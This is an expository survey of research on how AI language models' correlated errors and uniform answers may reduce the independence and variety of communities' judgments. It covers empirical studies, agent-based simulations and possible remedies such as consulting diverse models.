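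Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms hiring for the same kind of job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20 per cent got none. Many of these applicants may have been unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere if the other models make the same mistake.

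Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for independent voices to nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. By the same measure, human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three such tests. The answer treated as right was the one most of a hundred people had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

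The overlap can be much greater. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between the errors Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made in predictions about stocks. The three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, whereas three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9 per cent.

Models do not always fail together, though. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions, although all 17 models tested on a set of mathematics problems failed about 5 per cent of them. The paper also points out that correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often all the models fail at once. So a low effective number of voices weakens the majority, but we can't use it to work out how often no model will have the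 right answer.

### Questions with many good answers

Many questions that communities discuss have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models a hundred open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers to score how similar the replies were in meaning. Replies from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while replies paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

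Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison exaggerates the problem. Two replies to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they can score high on similarity even if their ideas differ. Of the pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied replies, and they objected that nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

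Later studies did compare models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that 23 models gave more uniform answers than human annotators did in almost every language tested. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" to avoid using similarity scores. Oak made up 95 per cent of the models' answers to that prompt, whereas 31 per cent of American students had named it first in an earlier survey.

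Parikh then gave each model one vote in the 14 categories with full data on people's answers. The models' votes were as varied as 2.2 equally common answers would be, and people's answers were as varied as 8.9. The comparison is rough, because the students listed as many examples as they could and each model gave only one. People were more uniform than the models in one category, countries, where two-thirds of the students named the United States and the models hardly ever did. Asking the models for something unusual only partly helped, since 44 per cent of their answers to "Name an unusual fruit" were durian. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) calls such agreement "false plurality", in which several systems seem to offer independent views but return the same narrow range of answers.

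It matters more if everyone learns the same way to solve a problem than if everyone names the same tree. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that leading models, when asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked a hundred times for a piece about a famous physicist, the models covered about 6 per cent of the names on a Wikipedia list. All these answers were acceptable, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the lack of variety. But on Hong and Page's account, people who all learn one method will tend to get stuck in the same places.

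In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Dustin Wright, Sarah Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the range of factual claims made by 27 AI models. They gave each model 200 different prompts on each of 155 topics and sorted the resulting 70 million claims by meaning. The range had grown in most model families since 2022, which counts against the idea that AI must keep narrowing what people hear. Still, up to forty pages from a Google search on each topic contained a range of claims at least 18.7 per cent wider than GPT-5 produced, and GPT-5 was the most varied model tested. Models that drew on web pages before answering made more varied claims than those that relied on their training, and small models made more varied claims than large ones.

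Few people read forty pages, so someone who asks a chatbot may learn as much as someone who reads the top search result. The comparison with forty pages is more relevant to a whole society, whose members might read different pages. The claims were also unevenly spread across cultures. For five of eight countries, the models reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language edition, and they did not reflect the local edition significantly more for any of the eight.

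### Are the models becoming more alike?

Whether model outputs are becoming more alike depends on what researchers measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures of content and style. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but different models moved further apart on 14 of 21.

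Some of the largest differences were in how models end their replies and how rich their vocabulary is, which will hardly matter to a town council. On content, comparing whole replies showed models growing more alike, but comparing them sentence by sentence showed models moving about 10 per cent further apart. Qiu and colleagues found that the sentence-by-sentence measure agreed better with people's judgments of meaning, so the growing differences probably aren't just stylistic.

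Parikh found no general trend after accounting for the difference between small and flagship models. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families became more conventional in later releases, while several recent Claude models became less so.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the similarity between companies' models to overlapping collections of web text, similar designs and similar training methods. Parikh looked at models whose developers had published versions from several training stages. Models trained only on large amounts of text already favoured the usual answer in more than half the categories. The next stage, in which developers train a model on examples of good replies, made it settle on that answer much more often. More competition between companies may not bring more variety if they all train their models this way. The similarity between models also limits what a community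 can gain by consulting several of them.

### How advice changes what people write and think

Similar advice makes people more alike only if they use it. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the AI-assisted stories were better, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also about 10 per cent more similar. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains while the group produces a narrower range of stories. The eleven communities face the same dilemma when they copy the 0.8 adviser.

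Writers who use the same AI may not notice that their ideas are becoming more alike. Also in 2024, Barrett Anderson and colleagues had 36 people brainstorm with either ChatGPT or a deck of cards meant to prompt unusual ideas. Each person's ideas were about as varied with either tool. But different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT, a similarity that no one could have seen from their own list.

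Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found a similar effect in argumentative essays written with a model trained on human feedback, but not in those written with an earlier model without this training. The added similarity came from the model's text. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so there was no sign that the writers had begun to think alike.

By contrast, in a 2025 experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, a group's ideas became more diverse, though no more creative, when participants saw many ideas from ChatGPT alongside ideas from earlier participants. The AI ideas may have supplemented other people's ideas rather than replacing them. The experiment had more than 800 participants from over 40 countries, and it was closer to a real community than most experiments are because ideas passed from person to person.

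Advice can also change opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who used a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers in a later survey also moved towards it. If millions of people used the same slanted assistant, it could shift all their opinions in one direction, though nobody knows how long the shift would last.

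Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found in 2023 that ChatGPT could sway moral judgments too. Americans read its advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and their judgments moved towards that advice. Most of them said they would have judged the same way without it. But ChatGPT's advice sometimes favoured the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, so advice like this could divide people as easily as unite them. An influential adviser makes people more alike only if its advice is also consistent, which makes the growing repetitiveness that Qiu and colleagues measured more important.

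Greater agreement can also be an improvement. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These people probably became more like their neighbours because they had heard better evidence, and Ding and Pivato have no reason to object to that kind of correlation.

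Most of these experiments measured individuals, so they do not show what shared advice does to a community. Members of a church or town council may argue with the advice, ask someone to check it, or notice that they have all received the same answer. They could also strengthen its influence by repeating it to one another as if each had reached it separately.

### Whole sciences and the game of Go

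In the largest study of whole communities, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers. Physics World reports that the papers appeared between 1980 and 2025 in physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine.

According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* uses the term "lonely crowds" for the resulting popular topics, where many papers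 cite the same work but interact less with one another.

This evidence is about whole fields and isn't good evidence about shared advisers. Zhao (2026) explains in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* that the study counted every type of AI back to early machine learning. Much of the research therefore used specialized tools that gave no advice. Such tools need a lot of data, so they may draw scientists towards data-rich topics, and scientists already working on those topics may have been more likely to adopt them. The fall in the range of topics is also small.

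The findings fit a warning that the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett gave in *Nature* in 2024. They fear that science will develop "monocultures of knowing", in which scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI. Just as a field planted with a single crop can be productive until a disease arrives that the crop cannot resist, a science with one dominant approach might publish more while becoming more vulnerable to that approach's mistakes. They also warn of "monocultures of knowers", in which people treat AI as having no standpoint of its own and let it replace people with many different ones. Their article argues that this could happen and does not measure whether it has, but it explains why scientists might not notice the problem, since each of them would be getting more done.

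Go is a more hopeful case. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After AI programs surpassed the best humans in 2016, the players made better moves and more new ones. A whole community learned from similar advisers and broke out of old habits. But Go has an agreed standard of success and advisers far better than any human, so it is closer to the last row of the table than most communities' problems are. The players could also all be adopting the same new moves, so more new moves do not necessarily mean more variety.

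In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) tries to reconcile the two kinds of finding. He argues that AI first reduces variety by steering people towards its most probable answers, but that the resulting standard forms are easier to carry from one field to another, so people can combine them in new ways. He predicts that novelty will then rise, provided that people select and rework what AI gives them instead of just accepting it. Researchers could test this theory, and the recovery it predicts may not happen.

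### Encyclopedias and search engines

Communities shared sources long before chatbots. Many families owned the same encyclopedia, and today Google handles most of the world's web searches. In an experiment reported in 2017, Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley had people write new Wikipedia articles on chemistry and posted a random half of them online. The wording of later scientific papers moved closer to that of the posted articles. Because they chose at random which articles to post, the experiment is better evidence of one source influencing a whole field than anything yet available for chatbots.

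Search tools may have narrowed science as well, though the evidence is disputed. In 2008 James Evans reported that as more journals went online, scientists cited fewer and more recent articles. Vincent Larivière and colleagues replied the next year that citations had become less concentrated over the twentieth century. A shared search tool can make both widely read and obscure work easier to find.

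A search engine usually lists several pages by different authors, so two towns asking the same question can still read different answers. A chatbot combines its sources into one reply, even if it provides links. Wikipedia also has one article per topic in each language, but everyone can see the article, its sources and the arguments behind it. If one town corrects a mistake there, the next town will read the corrected version. When a chatbot makes the same mistake in thousands of private conversations, a town that notices it can correct its own records but can't find out which other towns have acted on the same advice.

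## Simulated communities that consult the same AI system

No one has yet been able to observe many communities relying on the same AI system for decades, so researchers use simulations. In the simulation closest to this question, by Fazelpour and colleagues, simulated drug-development teams search a landscape with or without an AI adviser.

In their model, 100 teams each make twenty yes-or-no decisions, which allows about a million strategies. The AI can advise on ten of the decisions, such as how to analyse the data, but not on the other ten, such as how to work with patients. Each team can also explore some decisions unaided: five, ten or fifteen of the twenty, depending on how capable the community is. In every round, a team makes one of three moves:

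- It copies the whole strategy of its most successful neighbour in the network. Teams try this in 10 per cent of rounds in the main runs.
- It asks the AI for advice.
- It explores, by changing one random decision among those it can handle unaided.

A team adopts a change only if it raises the team's score, and each move takes up the whole round even if the team gains nothing. If teams ask the AI in half of the rounds in which they aren't copying, they explore in 45 of every 100 rounds instead of 90.

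In the basic version, the AI gives every team the same answer. It finds the highest-scoring team in the community and passes on that team's choices for the ten decisions. The AI therefore connects teams that may be far apart in the network, because it lets every team copy part of the leader's strategy.

The results depend on how separable the two halves of the problem are. In the main runs, the value of each decision depends on that decision and nine others. In a fully separable problem, all ten are in the same half, so teams can settle the AI's half without considering the rest. In the least separable problems, four of the ten are in the other half.

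### Quick gains and lost variety

Fazelpour and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. They measured variety as the average number of decisions on which two teams differed, summed over the whole run. Nearly every community ended with a single shared strategy, with or without AI, so this sum measures transient diversity.

The AI reduced variety in every setting, by 25 per cent on average. It reliably raised final scores only when at least eight of the ten choices behind a decision's value lay in the same half, and mainly when teams asked for advice at a low or moderate rate. When fewer than eight did, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use lowered final scores.

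Losing variety was not always harmful. On separable problems, the AI substantially reduced variety but also helped most, because teams were converging on choices that suited nearly all of them. Evidence that chatbots make people's answers more alike therefore doesn't by itself show that communities will find worse answers.

Early results were also a poor guide to later ones. In the first tenth of the run, communities at every skill level gained substantially from the AI. By the end, communities whose teams could explore only five decisions still had a small advantage, but those whose teams could explore fifteen had often fallen behind similar communities without AI.

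Fazelpour and colleagues identify two causes, one of which is premature convergence. The AI spreads the leader's choices before other teams have time to develop something better, much as fast networks do in earlier models.

The other is time lost on advice that doesn't fit. Suppose the leading team tests its drugs on mice and uses a program designed for mouse data to predict which ones will work. A team that works with zebrafish asks the AI, which recommends the mouse program. The team tries it, gets worse results and rejects it, losing a round it could have used to explore. If many teams lose many rounds this way, they make fewer discoveries, and their neighbours have less worth copying.

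### Random advice and fitted advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, the AI picked a team at random from the ten best and passed on that team's choices. On separable problems, this preserved the benefits of AI even when teams used it heavily. It did not help on problems whose halves depended on each other, because a team that studies zebrafish gains nothing when the AI picks at random among ten teams that all study mice.

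The other remedy was to tailor the advice to each team. When a team asked, the AI identified which single change to the team's ten decisions would raise its score the most. This improved final scores across a much wider range of problems. At low rates of use, it also kept variety as high as in communities without AI, or slightly higher.

The fitted AI differed from the basic one in several ways, so Fazelpour and colleagues built another version to find out which mattered. Like the basic AI, this version copied all ten choices from an existing team, but it picked the team whose choices would work best for the team asking. It too did much better than the basic AI, so much of the improvement comes from fitting the choices to the team that asks.

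On fully separable problems, the fitted AI did slightly worse than random advice. It always recommended the best next step, which may have led teams to the nearest local optimum, whereas teams exploring on their own accept any step that helps. Wu's simulated scientists had a similar problem when they copied only the best solution they could see. An AI that could recommend two changes at once did better. Teams also gained more from AI when they focused their own exploration on decisions the AI couldn't advise on.

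Fazelpour and colleagues stress how idealized the fitted AI is. It knows everything about how each team works and predicts the effect of each change perfectly. To give an AI this knowledge, real teams would have to write down much that they know only from practice, and a monastery or a town council might find this even harder than a laboratory would. An AI that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse, but this test doesn't capture the tendency of real systems to make the same mistakes across teams.

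The teams are idealized too. They see at once whether advice has helped, so bad advice only wastes one round. Real researchers often ask for help because they can't judge the answer, and the damage from bad advice may not appear for years. The teams also have no beliefs of their own, so the model can't show whether fitted advice would confirm people's prejudices or drive groups apart. For this reason, Fazelpour and colleagues warn against taking their results as an endorsement of personalized AI.

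An earlier model by O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, gives another reason for caution. The AI advised on four of twenty decisions, and the fitted version found the best of the sixteen possible combinations for each agent. When agents used it three-quarters of the time instead of exploring, their community did worse in the long run than one with no AI. On a more rugged landscape, heavy use of fitted advice helped, which may partly explain why such advice does better in their later model.

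Under heavy AI use, the community in which only half the agents had AI did best. The agents with AI made large gains early, the others kept exploring, and each half could copy the other's discoveries. If this holds more widely, a society may not need to keep every community away from AI, as long as some keep searching without it and the rest can learn from them.

### When people stop finding out for themselves

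The simulated teams in Fazelpour's model ask the AI at a fixed rate. In practice, people will use it more if it works well for them, which can leave too few people investigating. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a version of this problem in 1988. Copying others takes little effort, and it works well while most people are learning about the world for themselves. As more people copy, fewer notice when the world changes, and the copied behaviour goes out of date. Copying stops spreading once it is no better than learning for oneself, so the population ends up no better off than if nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

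*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI to Rogers' model of social learning. A thousand agents live in a world that has a 1 per cent chance of changing in each round. An agent who investigates finds the right behaviour with probability 0.627. Agents can also copy one another or ask the AI, both without penalty. The AI learns from the whole population and is right as often as its average member. The population's success settled at about 0.58, the same as when agents could only investigate for themselves. This did not change when asking the AI carried a smaller penalty than copying other people, or when the AI was more reliable than copying.

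Making the AI unavailable whenever people would do better alone reduced their reliance on it but did not change the average. The population improved when people checked the AI's answer and investigated for themselves if it was wrong. A person who does this fails only when both the AI and her own investigation fail. If the AI is right 58 per cent of the time, her chance of success is 1 − 0.42 × 0.373, or about 0.84. This assumes that she can recognize a wrong answer, which is easier for a recipe than for a school reform.

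Relying on AI may also make people worse at investigating. In another version of the simulation, each use of the AI reduced a person's chance of learning successfully on her own by a tenth, so ten uses would cut that chance to about 35 per cent of its original level. The population then did worse than when people checked the AI's answers without losing skill. The population mostly avoided this decline if people could also learn from one another, because they gradually turned from the AI to other people.

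Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a related danger in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. People in the model need general knowledge, such as how investments work, and knowledge of their own case, such as how much risk they can afford. A person who studies her own case also adds a little to her community's general knowledge. An AI that gives good personal advice removes much of her reason to study. She benefits, but fewer people renew the shared knowledge as it goes out of date. In the model, people's welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls.

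In the worst case, general knowledge disappears altogether and even perfect personal advice becomes useless. This happens only if the AI is accurate enough and people's effort changes by more than 4 per cent when the benefit of that effort changes by 1 per cent. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. If AI systems generate some knowledge themselves, the collapse is only partial.

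*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of this model, stresses that collapse is not guaranteed and calls for research to measure how responsive effort is. It cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. That fits the model, but a fall in posting doesn't necessarily mean that people know less.

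The knowledge-collapse model also counts against separation. It divides the population into "islands" that share knowledge only internally, and larger islands are always better for welfare and more resistant to collapse. The model gives a good reason to pool what people have learned. But people on these islands never have to choose which option to investigate, so the model leaves out the main danger of pooling, which is that people settle on one option too early.

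### Is a shared AI system a royal family?

An AI system that everyone consults closely resembles Bala and Goyal's royal family, the five people whose bad luck could turn a society against the better option. In a version by Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015), every member of the public sees all the royals and her next-door neighbours. The royals see one another, and just one of them sees a single member of the public. If nobody's private evidence is very strong, such a society may never learn the truth, however large it is.

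Real people can also settle on a wrong consensus. *Learning in Networks*, by Choi, Goyal and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants each received a private clue, guessed, and then revised their guesses repeatedly after seeing their neighbours' guesses. Royal-family networks were more likely to sustain a wrong consensus than the other two kinds tested. Networks made up of loosely connected groups were more likely to remain divided.

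An AI system resembles the royals in its audience, because everybody sees the royals and nearly everybody could consult the same chatbot. It resembles them less in its sources. The royals have only a few results of their own and see almost none of the public's, whereas an AI system draws on the writing of millions of people. If it reported everyone's results and gave each its proper weight, the society would become more like Zollman's complete group. That group can also give up a good option too soon, but because of bad luck in the evidence as a whole rather than in five people's share of it.

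An AI system is therefore like a royal family to the extent that people give its answers more weight than the supporting evidence deserves. This could easily happen with the four-day school week if a chatbot's answers to towns about it rely entirely on a report on three schools.

The same problem could arise if people consult several AI systems and count them as independent when they aren't. If Bala and Goyal's five royals each ran a separate trial, the chance that all five would fail would be about 1 per cent. It would rise to 40 per cent if they all repeated the result of one trial and the public counted it five times.

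*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why an AI that draws on everyone's views may not prevent a few people from having too much influence. In the paper's model, each person starts with one piece of evidence about some quantity and repeatedly averages her estimate with those of her contacts. The AI averages everyone's current estimates and reports the result, which people average into their own.

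Even without AI, the larger of two groups in a society can have too much influence. Suppose it contains two-thirds of the people, and any two people are ten times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. The model's formula for who listens to whom then gives the larger group's evidence about 78 per cent of the weight instead of 67. An AI that gives the larger group more than 80 per cent of the weight in its training data always makes matters worse. An AI that favours the smaller group can help when the two are moderately segregated, but it can do harm when they are hardly segregated or almost completely so.

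An AI that updates quickly learns from opinions that its own earlier answers have shaped. If it updates too fast, essentially no weighting of its training data improves learning across the whole range of societies considered. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) also finds that distortions can reinforce themselves when AI output spreads among people and returns as training data, and that the shape of the network affects the risk.

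Collins and colleagues, by contrast, found that an AI did harm by updating too rarely. The results differ because the world in their model keeps changing and people keep investigating it, so an AI that rarely updates gives outdated advice. In the averaging model, the truth never changes and nobody receives new evidence after the start, so an AI that updates often can only repeat what people already think.

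Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with local ones, each specializing in a topic that one group knows about. Local AIs improved learning on every topic, and replacing them with a global AI made it worse on at least one. These results depend largely on the model's assumptions, so they support giving communities their own systems less strongly than they seem to. People who know nothing about a topic start with an estimate of zero, and their contacts average it in as if it were evidence. Each local AI is trained only on the people who know the topic, so it is bound to help.

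An AI that averages opinions may also increase agreement without bringing people closer to the truth. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (2025) models an AI "oracle" that reports the average opinion in a community and has no other access to the truth. It conjectures that when only some people in a community have access to the truth, consulting the oracle will tend either to bring opinions to the truth or just to reduce polarization. An outside observer may find it hard to tell which has happened.

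### Evidence, conclusions or methods

These models give different warnings partly because their AI systems spread different things.

| What the AI spreads | Independence it reduces | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Limited contact | Every community learns from every trial | All give up a good option after the same bad luck |
| Conclusions | Separate sources | A reliable answer reaches communities that lacked one | One mistake spreads everywhere and looks like agreement |
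| Methods | Variety of methods | Weaker communities search better | All get stuck in the same place |

A chatbot can spread evidence, a conclusion and a measure of success in one reply. If a town asks about a four-day school week, the chatbot might report how test scores changed elsewhere, conclude that the idea is bad, and suggest judging any trial by test scores. The town could use the evidence but reject the conclusion and choose its own measure.

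The AI in the averaging model spreads conclusions, as does the AI in Collins's model, which tells people what to do without giving reasons. Fazelpour's basic AI is harder to classify. The decisions it passes on concern research methods, but in the model they are parts of a finished solution, and the teams keep searching in the same way as before. Since the AI tells every team what the leader is currently doing, the result mainly concerns too much contact between teams.

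Real chatbots may not provide that kind of contact, because a system trained on last year's writing lacks information about what the most successful town is trying this month, although one that searches the web might have it. The basic AI in the simulation also can't mislead anyone for long, because the teams test whatever it recommends. So the simulation most directly about shared AI provides little evidence about the danger that worries many critics, in which communities lose their separate sources and all believe the same false claim.

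The fitted AI comes closest to spreading a method, because it replaces trial and error with a rule of always taking the best next step. But none of these models includes solvers like Hong and Page's, who start with different ways of searching and might all learn the same one from an AI. The ring of eight points showed that learning the same way of searching could leave every solver doing at least as well alone while making the group worse. A larger simulation could test how often that happens.

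### What the models leave out

Most of these AI systems only pass on or combine what people already know, but Collins and colleagues tested one that investigates the world for itself. The population's understanding improved substantially when the system investigated successfully using few resources, but the population did worse when the system often reached wrong conclusions, unless people checked its answers.

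An AI that produced new evidence could be especially useful to a group like Zollman's doctors. An AI-run laboratory could keep testing treatments the doctors had abandoned, so exploration would continue even though every doctor used the same source. None of these simulations includes such a laboratory.

We can also learn little from these models about an AI that outperforms every human group. Fazelpour's basic AI can't recommend a set of choices that no team has already adopted, and the fitted versions look only one or two changes ahead. If an AI could find the best of the million strategies for everyone, variety among the teams would no longer have value for that problem. The teams could all adopt the AI's answer and check that their scores had risen. But a community that can't check the answer would have to trust the AI, and there might be no independent group left to tell the community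 when its trust was misplaced.

Fazelpour's and Collins's simulations each contain a single AI system, so they can't show how much it would help to have several that make different mistakes. They also don't include community members arguing with each other about whether to follow the AI's advice.

The largest omission is advice about values. An AI can identify the best-performing team only because all the teams measure success in the same way. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that a single measure of a society's understanding can hide whose experience it represents. If communities had different standards of success, an AI would have to know what each one wanted, and advice fitted to each community might then have a new benefit. The AI could tell a town that wants its young people to stay about an arrangement that another town had tried and rejected because of its effect on test scores.

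The same AI might also gradually persuade all the towns to care most about test scores. In these simulations, advice can change what people do or believe, but never the standard by which they judge the result.

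## Ways to keep communities independent, and what they cost

A town that thinks it relies too heavily on the same chatbot as its neighbours could have less contact with those neighbours, consult more than one AI system, train a system on its own residents' judgments, form its own view before asking the chatbot, or give up AI altogether. These options protect different kinds of independence, and not all of them reduce the influence of a shared chatbot.

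### Less contact between communities

The Zollman effect is a reason for communities to share fewer results with one another, but sharing less does not make their sources independent. Two towns that stop talking but keep consulting the same chatbot may even be worse off, because neither can find out that the other got an identical answer.

In laboratory experiments, groups with occasional contact did at least as well as groups with none. Even moderate distance slows the spread of good ideas. American doctors had a polio vaccine from 1955, but many Amish families had still not taken it in 1979, when an outbreak paralysed ten people in Amish communities. The virus had come from a religious community in the Netherlands by way of Canada, spreading through groups that were in contact with one another but had too little contact with doctors to stop it.

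Like-minded people who talk mainly among themselves also tend to become more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. The groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal and those from conservative Colorado Springs more conservative, while opinions within each group became more alike. One meeting can't show what decades of separation would do, but if the pattern holds, separation increases variety between communities while reducing it within them, and may leave each less willing to learn from the others.

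### Are different companies' systems different enough?

Consulting several AI systems provides independent sources only if the systems make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of independent voices, the three systems count as 1.2 forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would count as 2.1.

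Newer models seem to be no more independent in what they rank as important. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 models from 11 companies with people who had highlighted web pages for their own purposes. Each model ranked the sentences on 120 pages by importance. After adjustment for sentence position and length, the typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. Pairs of models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024, though the smallest models agreed no more than readers did. Part of the gap between models and readers comes from the method, which used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's. Even so, a town that asks several leading systems to summarize a report will probably get summaries that omit many of the same things.

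In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and recorded how often each chose actions that expressed values such as security or tradition. The models' value profiles were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, while correlations between the profiles of 47 Americans ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. This exaggerates the difference, because each person answered about 110 questions and most models answered 15,000, so chance affected the people's profiles far more. Two models could also have the same overall profile and disagree about many particular dilemmas. People and models look much more similar on simple moral verdicts in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), where leading models agreed with one another 91 per cent of the time and human annotators agreed with one another 88 per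 cent of the time.

A town might do better to choose AI systems by how much they differ than by who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much space they saved by compressing two models' replies together instead of separately. A large saving means the replies share a structure, which suggests that the models produced them in similar ways. Among 38 models, pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models selected for this kind of difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups, a useful gain that still leaves most of the shared error in place.

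### What people do with several advisers

People also have to make sense of conflicting advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants got advice from one, three or five AI advisers, which were simple statistical programs that were each right 70 per cent of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five gave no further benefit. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

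A town should expect some disagreement from good, independent advisers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often such advisers would split, with at least two on each side. If twenty advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, but they will split on about 61 per cent of questions. People who treat every split as a failure would therefore discard good advice.

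How often advisers agree is a rough test of their independence. Five independent advisers, each right 80 per cent of the time, would all agree on only about a third of yes-or-no questions (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.33). If a town's five AI systems agree on nearly everything, either the questions are easy for them or the systems are not independent.

### Populations of AI models

The number of models in use may matter more over time, because developers train new models partly on text that earlier ones wrote. A model that learns repeatedly from its own output loses information and compounds its errors, which researchers call model collapse. People who rely on such models could end up with a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas, which is called knowledge collapse. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether a population of models resists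 knowledge collapse better than a single model.

Hodel and West started with identical copies of a small language model and a fixed amount of text from Wikipedia. They gave all the text to one model, or divided it equally among two, four or sixteen. Each model trained on its share and then wrote continuations of passages from it. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled everything the models had written, divided it equally among them again, and repeated the cycle for ten rounds. They scored the models on how well they predicted genuine Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on.

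The single model did best at first, because it had all the text to learn from, but it soon deteriorated. The group of sixteen models started badly and improved. On average over the ten rounds, a group of four did best in both of the model families tested. When Hodel and West used a model nearly three times as large, a group of sixteen did best. The best number of models also rose over the rounds. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with genuine text in each round narrowed the differences between the groups but hardly changed the best number.

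This is evidence for variety combined with contact, since every model could learn from the others' writing in every round. Hodel and West think variety helps because a model learns more from text unlike its own. But they also think that when the text gets bad enough, a model benefits from training on less of it, and each model in a large population gets a smaller share. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on less bad text rather than from variety. The models were thousands of times smaller than a modern chatbot and differed only in which text they had seen, so we can't infer from the result how many AI companies a society needs.

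Hodel and West suggest that governments could subsidize specialized systems that use less common data or serve minority communities, much as the United States exempts credit unions from federal tax. In their experiment, dividing the text made each model worse at first. A community with its own small system might likewise have to accept worse answers for years, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

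Variety can also go to waste if everyone defers to the same source. Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error*, built small societies of AI agents from four model families. The agents answered questions alone, then saw one another's answers, along with signs of confidence and status, and revised their own. The table shows how the groups' accuracy changed, in percentage points:

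| Society of agents | School mathematics | Questions from many subjects | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models and ways of reasoning | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Most competent agents have most influence | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 |
| Least competent agents have most influence | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 |

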